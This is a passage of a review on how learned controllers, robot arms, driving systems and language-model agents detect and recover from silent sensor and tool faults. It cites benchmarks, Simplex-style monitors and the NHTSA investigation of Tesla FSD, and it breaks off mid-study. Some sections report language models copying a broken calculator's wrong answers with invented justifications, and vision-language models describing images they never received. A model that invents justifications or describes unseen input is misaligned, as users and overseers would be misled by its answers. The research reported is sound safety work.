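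Pong was an exception. Across ten flickering games, recurrence gave no systematic advantage over feeding the network several recent frames at once. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the recurrent network scored 618 and the ordinary one 1,686. Recurrence did help when networks trained on complete screens were then tested with flicker. Both kinds lost much of their score, but the recurrent one kept more of it at every rate of flicker. However, a blank screen is an easy fault to recognise, and these results are little evidence of how either network would handle a frozen one.

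Imputation means filling in a missing value with an estimate. BI-PPO, which Wang, He and Tan (2019) describe in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Incomplete and Noisy Observations*, does this with a version of the Kalman filter placed in front of a PPO policy. Its inputs are the previous belief, the last action and whichever readings arrived, with a mark in place of each missing one. A neural network predicts the mean μ⁻ and covariance Σ⁻ of the next state. The covariance describes how uncertain each quantity is and how errors in different quantities go together. The filter then corrects the mean:

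μ = μ⁻ + F(x − μ⁻), where F = Σ⁻Hᵀ[H(Σ⁻ + N)Hᵀ]⁻¹H

Here x is the observation, N is the covariance of the sensor noise, and H is a matrix that keeps only the readings that arrived. Because F uses the covariance, a joint's measured position can improve the estimate of its missing speed. The policy receives both the mean and the covariance, so it can learn to act differently when the belief is uncertain.

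Wang and colleagues tested BI-PPO on eight simulated control tasks in which each reading had up to a 30% chance of going missing. It generally did much better than repeating the last known value, and better than recurrent versions of PPO that had ten times as much training. No method worked well on a double pendulum when many readings were missing, possibly because every reading matters in that task.

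When all the readings were present and clean, BI-PPO lost little reward compared with plain PPO and sometimes gained a lot. It scored 4,156 on HalfCheetah, compared with 1,549 for plain PPO, and 115 on Swimmer, compared with 118. It took 5.1 seconds to run each episode, while the recurrent versions took 2.7.

BI-PPO also computes the next covariance from the previous mean and action, leaving out the previous covariance, an approximation that matters in long gaps. In the corridor, this would be like resetting the variance at every step, so a robot that had gone fifty steps without a reading could appear as certain as one that had missed only one. BI-PPO depends on missing readings being marked. If a sensor sends a wrong value instead of a gap, the filter uses it as if it were correct. Wang and colleagues leave that case to future work and suggest treating such values as outliers, which the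 surprise test could do.

A more recent design, *MEMBOT* (Noronha and Liang, 2025), learns the whole belief. Noronha and Liang trained a recurrent encoder on demonstrations of ten robot-arm tasks, both to imitate the expert's action and to reconstruct the observation from the belief. They report that it kept 65–80% of its peak performance when half the observations were missing, while the baselines kept 10–30%. A missing observation arrives as all zeros, which effectively labels it as missing, since a working robot would hardly ever produce zeros in every reading at once. The belief is a list of numbers with no stated uncertainty, so unlike a Kalman filter's estimate, it doesn't show when the system has been running without readings.

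An agent can also rely less on each reading by committing to actions further ahead. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) reports that its long-horizon policy succeeded in 54% of runs on five hard manipulation tasks, and in 46.2% at a missing-observation rate of 70%. The horizon an agent needs depends on what it has to do while blind. In *Lights out* (2023), an agent learned to cross hidden parts of a maze. A training horizon of 3 steps was enough for a hidden set of forks, but a zigzag required 9. Recordings showed that the agent could get stuck repeating its last action until its sight returned.

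### Predicting what the sensors would have shown

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next given the agent's action. Designers usually train it to predict accurately. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) instead encouraged an agent to learn one by withholding most of its observations, a method they call observational dropout.

At each step, the agent gets the real observation with probability p. Otherwise, a second network produces a substitute from the previous observation and action. If the next observation is also missing, the network uses that substitute as the previous observation. The policy network gets no indication of whether an observation is real. Both networks are trained only to increase the reward, so the second one learns to predict observations only to the extent that doing so increases the reward.

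The task was to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it there. The agent still solved it when it observed only a tenth of the frames, and succeeded about half the time when it observed a twentieth. When it observed frames often, it didn't need predictions and never learned to make them. Even the useful models were inaccurate. In one model, the best policy balanced the pole at a tilt, and when that policy ran on the real cart, the pole stayed up for a while and then fell.

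This design fails with a frozen sensor because each real observation completely replaces the predicted one, so a good prediction cannot outweigh a bad reading. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) add a step that allows this in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*. Their agents' world model predicts a distribution over an internal state, then updates it with the new observation. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and updated distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ. It plays the same role as the test ratio in the Kalman filter, and in their tests it rose as they added noise.

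In Zollicoffer and colleagues' design, if the surprise is abnormally high, the agent looks for the combination of sensors that gives the lowest surprise and ignores the rest. Removing a sensor would normally cause surprise too, so they also remove sensors at random during training. An agent with a single sensor instead rejects an observation when the model reconstructs it too poorly, and acts on the model's own prediction.

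The multi-sensor version was tested in two driving and navigation simulators, with faults that included noise, glare, blocked views and delay, and the agent was not warned of any of them. It was consistently the most robust of the methods compared in one simulator, and in the other it still performed well as more sensors failed. It also handled random noise about as well as an agent trained on such noise, despite having no such training itself. This is probably because ignoring a noisy sensor turns an unfamiliar fault into a missing sensor, which the agent had practised for.

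At least one sensor always kept working in these tests, so the agent always had a reliable one to use. Choosing the least surprising sensor could also fail because that sensor may not be the most accurate. If a child runs into the road, a camera that shows the child may surprise the agent more than one frozen on an image of the empty road from a moment earlier.

An agent can act on predictions alone for only a limited time. Each predicted step builds on the one before, so errors accumulate as the prediction gets longer (*MEND*, 2026). One impossible step, such as a wall dissolving, makes everything predicted after it improbable too. *MEND* adds a detector that scores the predicted states themselves, so unlike a test of incoming readings, it can work when no readings arrive.

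### Weighting two kinds of sensing

A legged robot can sense the ground with cameras or lasers before it steps, or with its legs after it has stepped. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal that combines the two. Its inputs are a map of terrain heights around each foot and proprioception, the robot's sense of its own joints and body movement.

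A recurrent network combines the terrain map and leg sensor readings with its memory to form a draft belief. Another network uses that draft to compute a weight between 0 and 1 for each map feature. The final belief is the sum of the weighted map features and a processed version of the draft. When the map is unreliable, the weights can fall so that the controller relies mainly on the leg sensors.

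A teacher policy first learns by reinforcement learning with exact knowledge of the terrain. A student policy then learns from a damaged map to copy the teacher's actions and reconstruct the true terrain. The map has ordinary noise in 60% of cases, large offsets like those from drift or soft ground in 30%, and noise strong enough to simulate a complete loss of the map in 10%. On the real robot, the software fills gaps in the map with random values, so the controller gets no signal that data are missing.

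Miki and colleagues covered the robot's sensors and commanded it to climb and descend two steps. The robot bumped into the first step, revised its estimate of the terrain and climbed. On the way down it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance. It also completed a 2.2 km mountain hike without falling, although overhanging plants sometimes badly distorted its map.

A plausible but wrong map is harder to handle than random values. When the robot approached a foam block that looked solid, the controller relied on the map, prepared to step onto the block, and revised its estimate only when the foot sank in. This was safe because the drop was small. At a cliff edge, the cameras can't see the ground below, and Miki and colleagues say the policy assumes the surface continues, so the robot might step off. The policy uses uncertainty to estimate the terrain, but it hasn't learned to slow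 down or probe with a foot when uncertainty is high.

The learned weights seem to contribute less to the robustness than one would expect from the design. Miki and colleagues compared controllers with and without them by measuring how far the student's actions were from the teacher's. On standard stairs with a good map, the weights reduced the average squared difference from 0.961 to 0.854. With a very noisy map, they reduced it only from 1.438 to 1.387, a small change compared with the variation between trials. The weights mostly help the robot use a good map, and its ability to walk without one probably comes from memory and from training on damaged maps.

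The map improves performance enough to justify the difficulty of keeping it. An earlier controller with no terrain sensing began to fail on 20 cm steps and walked at 0.6 m/s. The new controller, which uses the map, reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm and walked at 1.2 m/s.

Newer systems differ mainly in how they move between vision and body sensing. *CAP* (2026) blends the two continuously on a humanoid robot, which comes closer to walking blind as its vision gets worse. The paper contrasts this with systems that switch outright, such as RENet, which changes to body sensing when its input reconstruction error passes a threshold. *PROOF* (2026) uses separate encoders for the terrain map and the last ten frames of body readings, and adds a fallback for unfamiliar conditions. Blending avoids abrupt changes in the robot's gait, but switching has the advantage of recording when the system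 stopped relying on vision.

### Training with failures

A policy with any architecture can be trained on simulated sensor failures. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017) call this sensor dropout in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*. Their simulated racing car had a camera, a laser scanner and physical measurements such as speed and position. During training, they randomly selected one of the seven possible non-empty combinations of these inputs, set the other sensors' features to zero and scaled up the selected sensors' features to compensate.

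Mild noise in the sensor readings lowered the score of a policy trained with sensor dropout by 9.8%, compared with 51.7% for the baseline. The baseline was three single-sensor policies and a controller that chose among them, so the gap reflects the different architecture as well as the dropout. In another test, with blocked sensors, the policy trained with dropout kept working while an ordinary multi-sensor policy did badly. But this test removes the broken sensor's data and rescales the rest, which assumes that the system has already detected the fault. It doesn't show what the policy does while a broken sensor is still sending data.

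Real sensor faults often last for a while, and training can imitate this too. Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, trained a traffic-light controller for one simulated junction. Its main inputs, for each group of lanes that get a green light together, are the longest queue and the time since the last green light. A failed sensor reports a queue of zero, the same reading a working sensor gives for an empty lane.

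At each step, a working sensor has a 1% chance of failing and a failed one has a 5% chance of recovering. A failure therefore lasts 1/0.05 = 20 steps on average, and each sensor is in a failed state 0.01/(0.01 + 0.05), or about 17%, of the time. A second scenario divides both chances by ten, so failures are rarer but last ten times as long. In a third, one input reads zero for two hours of a four-hour run.

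The table gives average travel times in seconds. With working sensors, the time was 202.0 under the controller and 300.4 under a conventional system that responds to traffic. Under a fixed timetable, which needs no sensors, it was 341.1. Dropout here means randomly switching off units inside the network during training, not whole sensors.

| Failure | What reads zero | Without dropout | With dropout |
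|---|---|---|---|
| Short and frequent | Single lanes | 314.5 | 222.3 |
| Short and frequent | Whole groups of lanes | 355.0 | 286.3 |
| Long and rare | Single lanes | 258.6 | 233.4 |
| Long and rare | Whole groups of lanes | 436.8 | 280.8 |
| One of two hours | A single lane | 222.9 | 214.6 |
| One of two hours | A whole group of lanes | 241.0 | 234.3 |

When sensors fail on single lanes, the damage is limited because a sensor on another lane in the same group can still detect the longest queue. When sensors fail across whole groups, the controller without dropout does worse in two of the three scenarios than the fixed timetable, which needs no sensors. The controller with dropout outperforms the timetable in every scenario, though its lead over the conventional system is sometimes small. Rodrigues and Azevedo also found that controllers trained without any failures became very unreliable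 once sensors began to fail.

Random failures may still leave a policy with one serious weakness. Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026), in *ADMISSABLE*, trained simulated walking robots against an adversary that chooses which reading goes missing. One reading is missing for a whole episode. The policy receives a zero in its place and a mark that shows which one is gone. Every 5,000 steps, the method measures the average return a_i when each reading i is missing, and sets the chance of removing that reading in proportion to

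1 / (a_i − l + ε)

where l is a lower bound on the returns and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If l is 0 and losing each of three readings leaves returns of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, the adversary removes them 57%, 29% and 14% of the time. It doesn't always remove the most damaging one, because that could make training unstable and let the policy forget how to handle the others.

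Stahlhofen and colleagues judged each policy by its return when its most important sensor reading was missing. Adversarial training beat uniformly random removal on all three robots, and the advantage grew with the number of readings. On Ant, which has 105 readings, the policy trained with random removal performed catastrophically. Random removal would drop each reading in only about 1% of episodes, so the policy had little practice without the most important one. Averaging returns across all possible missing readings could easily hide this weakness.

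How this kind of training affects performance when every sensor works is less well documented. Liu and colleagues found slightly lower scores at the end of training with sensor dropout. *Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) reports that a model trained with no missing data performed very well on complete data but poorly when some was missing. In the traffic study, dropout made little difference when nothing failed, but the figure of 202.0 with working sensors comes from a controller that had not trained on failures. Stahlhofen and colleagues give no scores with every reading present.

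Training on one type of sensor failure may not prepare an agent for another. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that an earlier robot policy, designed to depend less on each camera, still collapsed when it lost a camera completely. It also notes that several methods for handling missing data need further training for each new pattern of loss. Most of the training methods above replace lost input with blanks or zeros, often marked as missing, so they do not train a policy to treat a frozen image as unreliable.

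### Coping with a fault without detecting it

A policy can keep working through a sensor fault without representing the fault. Freeman and colleagues' policy receives real and predicted observations in the same form, so nothing in its input directly indicates which it is using. Sensor dropout may even train a policy to act the same whether or not a sensor has failed. Liu and colleagues added a loss that penalises the policy for choosing different actions with different sets of sensors. In one of their two algorithms, this loss and dropout together reduced the variance in steering between sensor sets from 0.333 to 0.029. That makes a sudden failure less dangerous, but the car's behaviour then gives little sign of it.

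A robot that keeps working after losing a sensor, without signaling the fault, no longer has a backup. Nobody knows to repair it, and the next failure may be one it can't handle. If it detects the first failure, it can slow down, call for help or switch to a safe state.

Designs that compare a prediction with a reading give the most usable fault signal. The Kalman filter provides a test ratio, and world models provide surprise or reconstruction error. BI-PPO could support the same kind of test because it predicts both a mean and a covariance. But its covariance may be too small after a long gap, so the first good readings could look like faults. The weights in Miki and colleagues' controller may drop when the map is bad, but the study doesn't test them as a fault detector. Ordinary recurrent policies and policies trained with dropout have no output for sensor health, so they would need a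 separate monitor.

An agent can respond to a mismatch between its predictions and observations without first deciding that a sensor is broken. *When World Models Lie* (2026) measures the distance between the internal state a world model predicted and the state it infers from the new observation. As the distance grows, a safety filter assumes larger errors in the model and becomes more cautious about which actions it allows. The distance can't show whether the prediction or the sensor reading is wrong, but caution is reasonable in both cases.

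Averaging prediction error over many readings can hide a fault. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) found that average prediction error revealed most changes to a simulated environment, but some looked no different from noise. Often at least one variable had changed noticeably, so monitoring the variables separately may catch more.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review, recommends recording which sensors support a belief and lowering the confidence assigned to it when those sensors conflict. The frozen-sensor filter in the corridor does neither. The review presents its safeguards for a model's memory as engineering requirements that still need direct tests. It found little research on what happens when that memory goes out of date.

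## Do robots and vehicles detect a failing sensor and fall back safely?

When a sensor becomes unreliable, a robot or vehicle needs a safer fallback than continuing as normal. Engineers usually build that fallback outside the learned controller. Recent tests suggest that learned controllers rarely give a usable sign that a camera has failed.

### A monitor and a simpler controller

The best-known fallback design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. A complex controller, which today might be a neural network, runs the machine in normal conditions. If the machine gets close to a state from which it could not recover, a monitor switches to a simpler controller whose behaviour engineers have verified within stated limits.

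The monitor has to hand over to the verified controller early enough to prevent a crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards stationary traffic and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 m to stop, plus another 15 m if the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond. The handover therefore has to start while the traffic is at least 90 m away, and at 60 m it is too late for the verified controller to avoid a crash.

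This calculation relies on a correct distance. Simplex was designed to protect against faulty control software, and a silent sensor fault can defeat it. If glare hides the traffic from the only forward camera, the learned controller and the monitor both receive data showing an empty road, and nothing in that data would trigger braking. The monitor therefore also has to check whether the readings are reliable, and the fallback has to work without the unreliable ones. A car can brake in a straight line with little more than wheel-speed readings, but it needs a view of the next lane to pull over.

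### Where it is safe to stop

In automated driving, the goal of the fallback is a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't finish its trip. A highly automated car has to reach that state by itself, while a driver-assistance system relies on the driver to take over, so its monitor has to warn the driver in time.

Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car is. Suppose fog has blinded the car's cameras and human drivers can see only 60 m. On the hard shoulder, a stopped car with its hazard lights on is out of the way of most traffic. In a live lane, a driver coming up behind at 30 m/s travels 45 m before reacting and needs another 75 m to stop, so would hit the car at about 27 m/s. It would be safer for the car to slow down gradually and follow the lane with its working sensors until it can pull off. If it can't sense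 the lane at all, stopping there may be the least bad option.

Robots have the same problem. An arm holding a cup can usually just stop, but a two-legged robot that stops in mid-step falls over.

### Missed faults and false alarms

How sensitive the monitor should be also depends on how much harm a stop does. Suppose a car's cameras degrade ten times a year, and every alarm makes the car stop. On a sensitive setting, the monitor catches nine of the ten faults and raises 50 false alarms. On a strict setting, it catches six and raises five. Suppose also that driving on with a missed fault does 100 units of harm, stopping on the hard shoulder does 1, and stopping in a live lane does 20. If the car can always stop on the shoulder, the sensitive setting does less harm over the year (159 units, against 411 for the strict one). If it always has to stop in a live lane, the strict setting does less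 (620 units, against 1,280).

| Setting | Missed faults | Stops | Total cost, hard shoulder | Total cost, live lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1 | 59 | 159 | 1,280 |
| Strict | 4 | 11 | 411 | 620 |

The sensitive setting is better if the car can always reach a hard shoulder, and the strict one if it always has to stop in a live lane. With these figures, a single stop is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is above 1% (1/100) on the hard shoulder or 20% (20/100) in a live lane. A monitor with one fixed threshold will therefore be wrong on some roads. Slowing down usually does less harm than stopping, so a car can reasonably do it on weaker evidence.

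### Driving models without a picture

Some developers want to use vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, to make or explain driving decisions. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of these models on DriveBench, a benchmark of 1,261 questions about 200 moments from real drives. The questions cover what other road users are doing, what they will do next and how the car should respond. The models answered with clean images, with 15 kinds of corruption such as fog, a splashed lens or a dead camera, and with completely black images.

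Several models did as well on black images as on clean ones. These are their accuracies on multiple-choice questions about the movement of nearby objects, where guessing would score about 33%:

| Model | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0% | 23.5% |

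Humans scored 93.3% with clean images, and corruption reduced their accuracy considerably. Some models' scores stayed steady, probably because they made little use of the images. The questions state which camera shows an object and where it is in the frame, which is often enough for a plausible guess. The largest Qwen2-VL model scored well below 33%, which is hard to do by guessing, so it may have declined to answer some questions.

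The models acknowledged the corruption only when the prompt mentioned it. When the question named the corruption, GPT-4o's accuracy with a dead camera fell by 12.9 percentage points, and some models began replying that they could not determine how an object was moving. Some of the lost accuracy reflects more honest answers, because the scoring counts such replies as wrong. But the fault is no longer silent once the prompt names it, so the result shows that models can respond to a warning and is little evidence that they would report a fault unprompted.

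Xie and colleagues also asked the models directly to identify the corruption or count the affected cameras. For sensor failures, the scores ranged from 9.0% for DriveLM, a model trained for driving, to 52.3% for the largest Qwen2-VL. For weather corruptions, the best score was 76.7%. Some models evidently had information about the fault that they didn't use in their ordinary answers. General-purpose models also describe images they never received, so the problem isn't specific to driving. All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, and they answered questions about still images without controlling a car.

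### Robot arms with faulty cameras

Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output movements for a robot arm. Many tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on which the best models succeed more than 95% of the time. The robot usually has one camera that views the whole scene and another on its wrist.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on these tasks after changing the conditions in seven ways. Image noise and blur reduced the success rate of π0, a widely used model, from 94.2% to 79.4%, and that of UniVLA from 95.2% to 25.3%. Moving the scene camera reduced success further, to 15.8% for π0 and 4.3% for UniVLA. A camera knocked out of position degrades silently, because it still delivers a sharp, current image. Blacking out every camera reduced success to nearly zero. When only the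 scene camera was blacked out, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time.

Newer models are more robust but still struggle when the camera is moved. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success across all the LIBERO-Plus conditions but 60.9% with a moved camera, where the best competing model scored 14.9 points higher. Fei and colleagues raised one model's success with moved cameras from 55.6% to 92.8% by retraining it on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations.

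Neither study measured whether a model detected the fault, and success rates are a poor substitute for that measurement. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested six models over about 196,000 simulated runs. When the object to be picked up was hidden from view, the models still succeeded 81–93% of the time. When a different object stood in its usual place, even the best model succeeded only 22% of the time. The models seem to reach for where the object normally is, so they can succeed without seeing it or detecting that it is hidden.

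Losing or delaying a whole camera was much more damaging. Average success was 10–29% with one view missing and 17–35% with one view out of date. When the benchmark made the two cameras contradict each other, for example by hiding an object from only one of them, success averaged 52–70%. A detector could use such a contradiction as evidence of a fault, but these models had no way to report faults.

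*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) also measured what the arm did when it failed. The table gives the results for π0.5, a successor to π0, with faults present from the start of a run. The policy also received the arm's joint positions. Strong contact means a force above 100 newtons for at least a quarter of a second.

| Camera fault | Success | Average size of movement command | Runs that displaced other objects | Runs with strong contact |
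|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 0.76 | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 0.58 | 14.0% | 1.3% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 0.71 | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 0.67 | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0% | 0.65 | 42.7% | 36.0% |

The arm made smaller movements when a camera failed, but it didn't stop. This was the closest it came to caution in these results, though the network may simply output smaller movements for an unfamiliar image. The smaller movements also gave little protection against a frozen camera, which caused strong contact in more than a third of runs. With a frozen wrist camera, the arm moved in almost the same direction as in a normal run for the first second, but by 2.5 to 4 seconds its direction was almost unrelated to that of a normal run. A monitor that tracked only the movements would therefore have had little evidence of a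 fault until the arm was already off course.

Besides stopping at the wrong moment, an arm can also drop what it is holding. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of runs, compared with 28.7% for a version trained without joint positions. Having joint positions as a second source of information made the arm safer here, even though the policy never reported a fault.

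Results on real robots depend heavily on the setup. In Suh and colleagues' tests, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials when the scene camera's image was black, though in two of the nine the arm touched something it shouldn't have. In a similar test in *LIBERO-VPro*, π0.5 succeeded in none of ten pick-and-place trials. The two studies used different robots, tasks and training. Joint sensing may also partly explain the gap, because Suh and colleagues' version without it failed all ten trials.

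Suh and colleagues then trained π0.5 with one camera blacked out in 20% of the examples. Success rose from 2.7% to 53.0% with a frozen scene camera, and from 0% to 30.0% with a frozen wrist camera. The policies trained with blackouts gave more attention to the working camera. Miki and colleagues' walking controller can similarly rely less on a bad terrain map. But copying this shift in attention into a policy trained without blackouts raised its success with a black scene camera only from 22.0% to 26.7%.

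A repair can also hide the fault and make the arm more likely to disturb its surroundings. When Suh and colleagues replaced the black scene image with the network's average internal representation of a normal one, success rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of runs that displaced other objects also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%. They suggest that the policy may have treated the replacement as a valid view and moved more freely. *RobustVLA* (2025) trains policies to act consistently despite noise and dead pixels, which improves robustness but likewise gives no warning of the fault.

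### The Tesla visibility investigation

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), has a detector for degraded cameras. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether the detector works. The agency opened the case on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility, and moved it to a more advanced stage in March 2026.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage of the investigation, lists nine crashes that killed one person and injured another. It defines the suspected defect as the detector's failure to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Tesla introduced the detector when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions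 that impaired its view, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A monitor that depends on the same sensor as the controller can miss that sensor's failure, because the glare or dust that hides a car can also hide the evidence that the camera is failing. At 30 m/s, a warning two seconds before impact leaves 60 m, less than the braking distance in the earlier example even if the driver reacts instantly.

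Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In April 2025, Tesla also said that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminates degradation from glare. When NHTSA wrote its summary, it did not know when the detector update had gone out or which cars had it.

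FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), citing Reuters, reports Tesla's broader position that drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary. That makes the driver the fallback, so the case depends on whether the driver gets enough warning. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also argued that several kinds of sensor can contradict each other and confuse the system. But a car can slow down whenever two sensors disagree, even if the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong.

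The new stage, an engineering analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes it as the step that typically precedes a recall. In July 2026, NHTSA demanded material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", according to the Chinese outlet 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which cites Electrek. The agency is also examining a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but a distracted driver is more likely to miss it.

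The case still seemed to be open on 5 December 2026, when an AI-generated article, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), described it as continuing. NHTSA has said that the crashes "raise concerns", which is not a finding of a defect. The nine crashes can't show how often the detector fails, because they leave out the times it warned a driver early enough. But NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

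### Should the detector be inside or outside the model?

A detector outside the model can use evidence that the model doesn't. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a detector to π0 without changing the policy. The detector uses the arm's joint positions and recent actions to predict how the camera image should move, then compares the prediction with the actual image. The Kalman filter's surprise test uses the same idea. If the joints have moved but the image hasn't, the camera may be frozen.

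If images arrive late or something covers part of the view, the system tries to correct the image and checks the resulting movements before the arm makes them. If the image is frozen, it suppresses the arm's motion. In simulation, the system raised success from 49.3% to 90.3% with a patch over the image and from 76.2% to 86.0% with delayed images. It stopped the arm safely in every frozen-camera trial. It did not measurably reduce success in undisturbed runs, which was 92.6–93.0% without the system and 93.0–93.8% with it.

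These are good results, but Yu and colleagues designed the system around the faults they tested. The system also relies on accurate joint readings. Its fallback is to stop moving, which suits a robot arm at a table better than a car in traffic.

A detector inside the model reads the network's internal representations, and it can be fast and cheap. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, measure how far the current representation is from those in the training demonstrations. With a single training example at distance d, their score is approximately

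u = 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)

where ℓ sets the scale. The score is 0 for an identical input, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. Separate scores for each camera, the instruction and the joint positions can indicate which input is unfamiliar. Computing a score took as little as a fiftieth of the time needed to compare two separately trained policies.

However, an unfamiliar input doesn't always cause failure, and a frozen frame from an ordinary run would get a low score on its own. Keller and colleagues also use scores that combine inputs. These can detect unfamiliar combinations of familiar inputs, and might catch an old image paired with a new arm position.

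Internal signals seem more useful for ranking risk than for deciding when to stop. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) measured how far a changed setup shifted the output of each model's image encoder. For four models, ranking setups by the shift in the wrist view also ranked them by how much success changed. But when the shift was used as a yes-or-no test for a significant drop in success, it was more accurate than always giving the most common answer in only one model (87% against 79%).

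Other papers disagree about how useful internal features are. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses them to estimate whether a task is progressing normally, and reports failure detection as good as or better than its baselines. It runs 5 to 20,000 times faster than an external monitor built on a large model. *ActProbe* (2026) argues that these features mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, so detectors that use them transfer poorly to new tasks. It uses only the policy's actions, but Suh and colleagues' results with frozen cameras show that actions can reveal a fault very late.

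The evidence favours having something outside the model decide whether to stop, because the models in these tests mostly kept answering or moving no matter what happened to their cameras. The model's internal scores can still inform that decision. But a separate monitor also needs data that the fault doesn't affect. Yu and colleagues' monitor could detect a frozen camera because it also had joint readings, whereas FSD's detector has no radar to check the cameras against.

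## Do language-model agents notice a silent tool fault, and do they recover?

A language-model agent can write that a result looks wrong, which a robot policy can't do. Agents do this for most explicit errors, but much less often when a tool returns a plausible wrong value. Even when they notice a fault, they don't reliably recover.

### A broken calculator

An early study, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), gave five language models a calculator that returned wrong answers with no error message. Each prompt contained one of 300 short arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and the calculator's output. The calculator changed a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign, so 25 might become 21, 205 or −25. The models tended to copy the wrong answer, sometimes with an invented justification. Their accuracy was up to 47% lower than their best results without a calculator.

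Sun and colleagues then warned the models that the tool sometimes gives incorrect answers and told them to verify those answers. The table shows how often each model still reached the right answer without examples or instructions to reason step by step.

| Model | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 82% |
| Command-R | 16% | 14% |
| Command-R+ | 57% | 76% |
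| Gemini 1.5 | 84% | 90% |

The models were better at rejecting a wrong answer than at replacing it. When Sun and colleagues asked them only to accept or reject outputs, half of which were wrong, GPT-3.5 judged 79% correctly without any warning, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When warned, the smaller models began to reject many correct outputs.

The models rejected wrong answers more often when many digits differed from the right answer, and much less often when the right answer was above a million. They also did better on sums they could solve themselves, though the larger models still rejected most wrong answers to sums they had failed to solve.

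The paper also covers a more natural fault in a simulated household robot. An object detector labels what the camera sees, and an action planner uses those labels to choose the robot's next action. If the detector labels a tomato as an apple, the planner gets no sign that the label is wrong, and a robot sent to fetch the tomato may never find it.

Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the outputs of both tools, the detector and the planner. They scored the models with F1, a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Warning the models that the detector could be wrong left their scores unchanged at 68 and 60. For the planner, a checklist of possible failures raised Gemini's score from 49 to 63 but GPT-4o's only from 43 to 44.

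### One fault in the middle of a task

An agent working on a task has to notice a fault without anyone asking it to judge a particular output. Kraishan tested whether agents do this in 1,920 trials with six models and 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, an established test of tool use. The benchmark's simulated environments include a file system, a trading account and a car, and a typical task is a conversation with five user requests.

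Each trial had either no fault or one of four faults. Three produced an error message: a timeout, a tool that was no longer available, and a call rejected as if one of its parameters had been renamed. The fourth was the silent corruption described earlier, which changes a value but keeps its type and shape.

In a task with T user requests, the fault hit the first eligible call from step ⌊T/2⌋ onwards, which is step 2 for a task with five requests. Timeouts and corrupted values could affect any tool, and both hit at a median of step 2, so timeouts are the fairest comparison for corrupted values. The other two faults could occur only when the agent called a particular tool, so they hit later, at a median of step 5. Corruption affected only one call, so an agent could get the right value by repeating it.

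Kraishan measured detection by having a separate language model read one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next. The model judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, and was not told whether the trial contained a fault. It also judged a call from the middle of each clean trial as a baseline.

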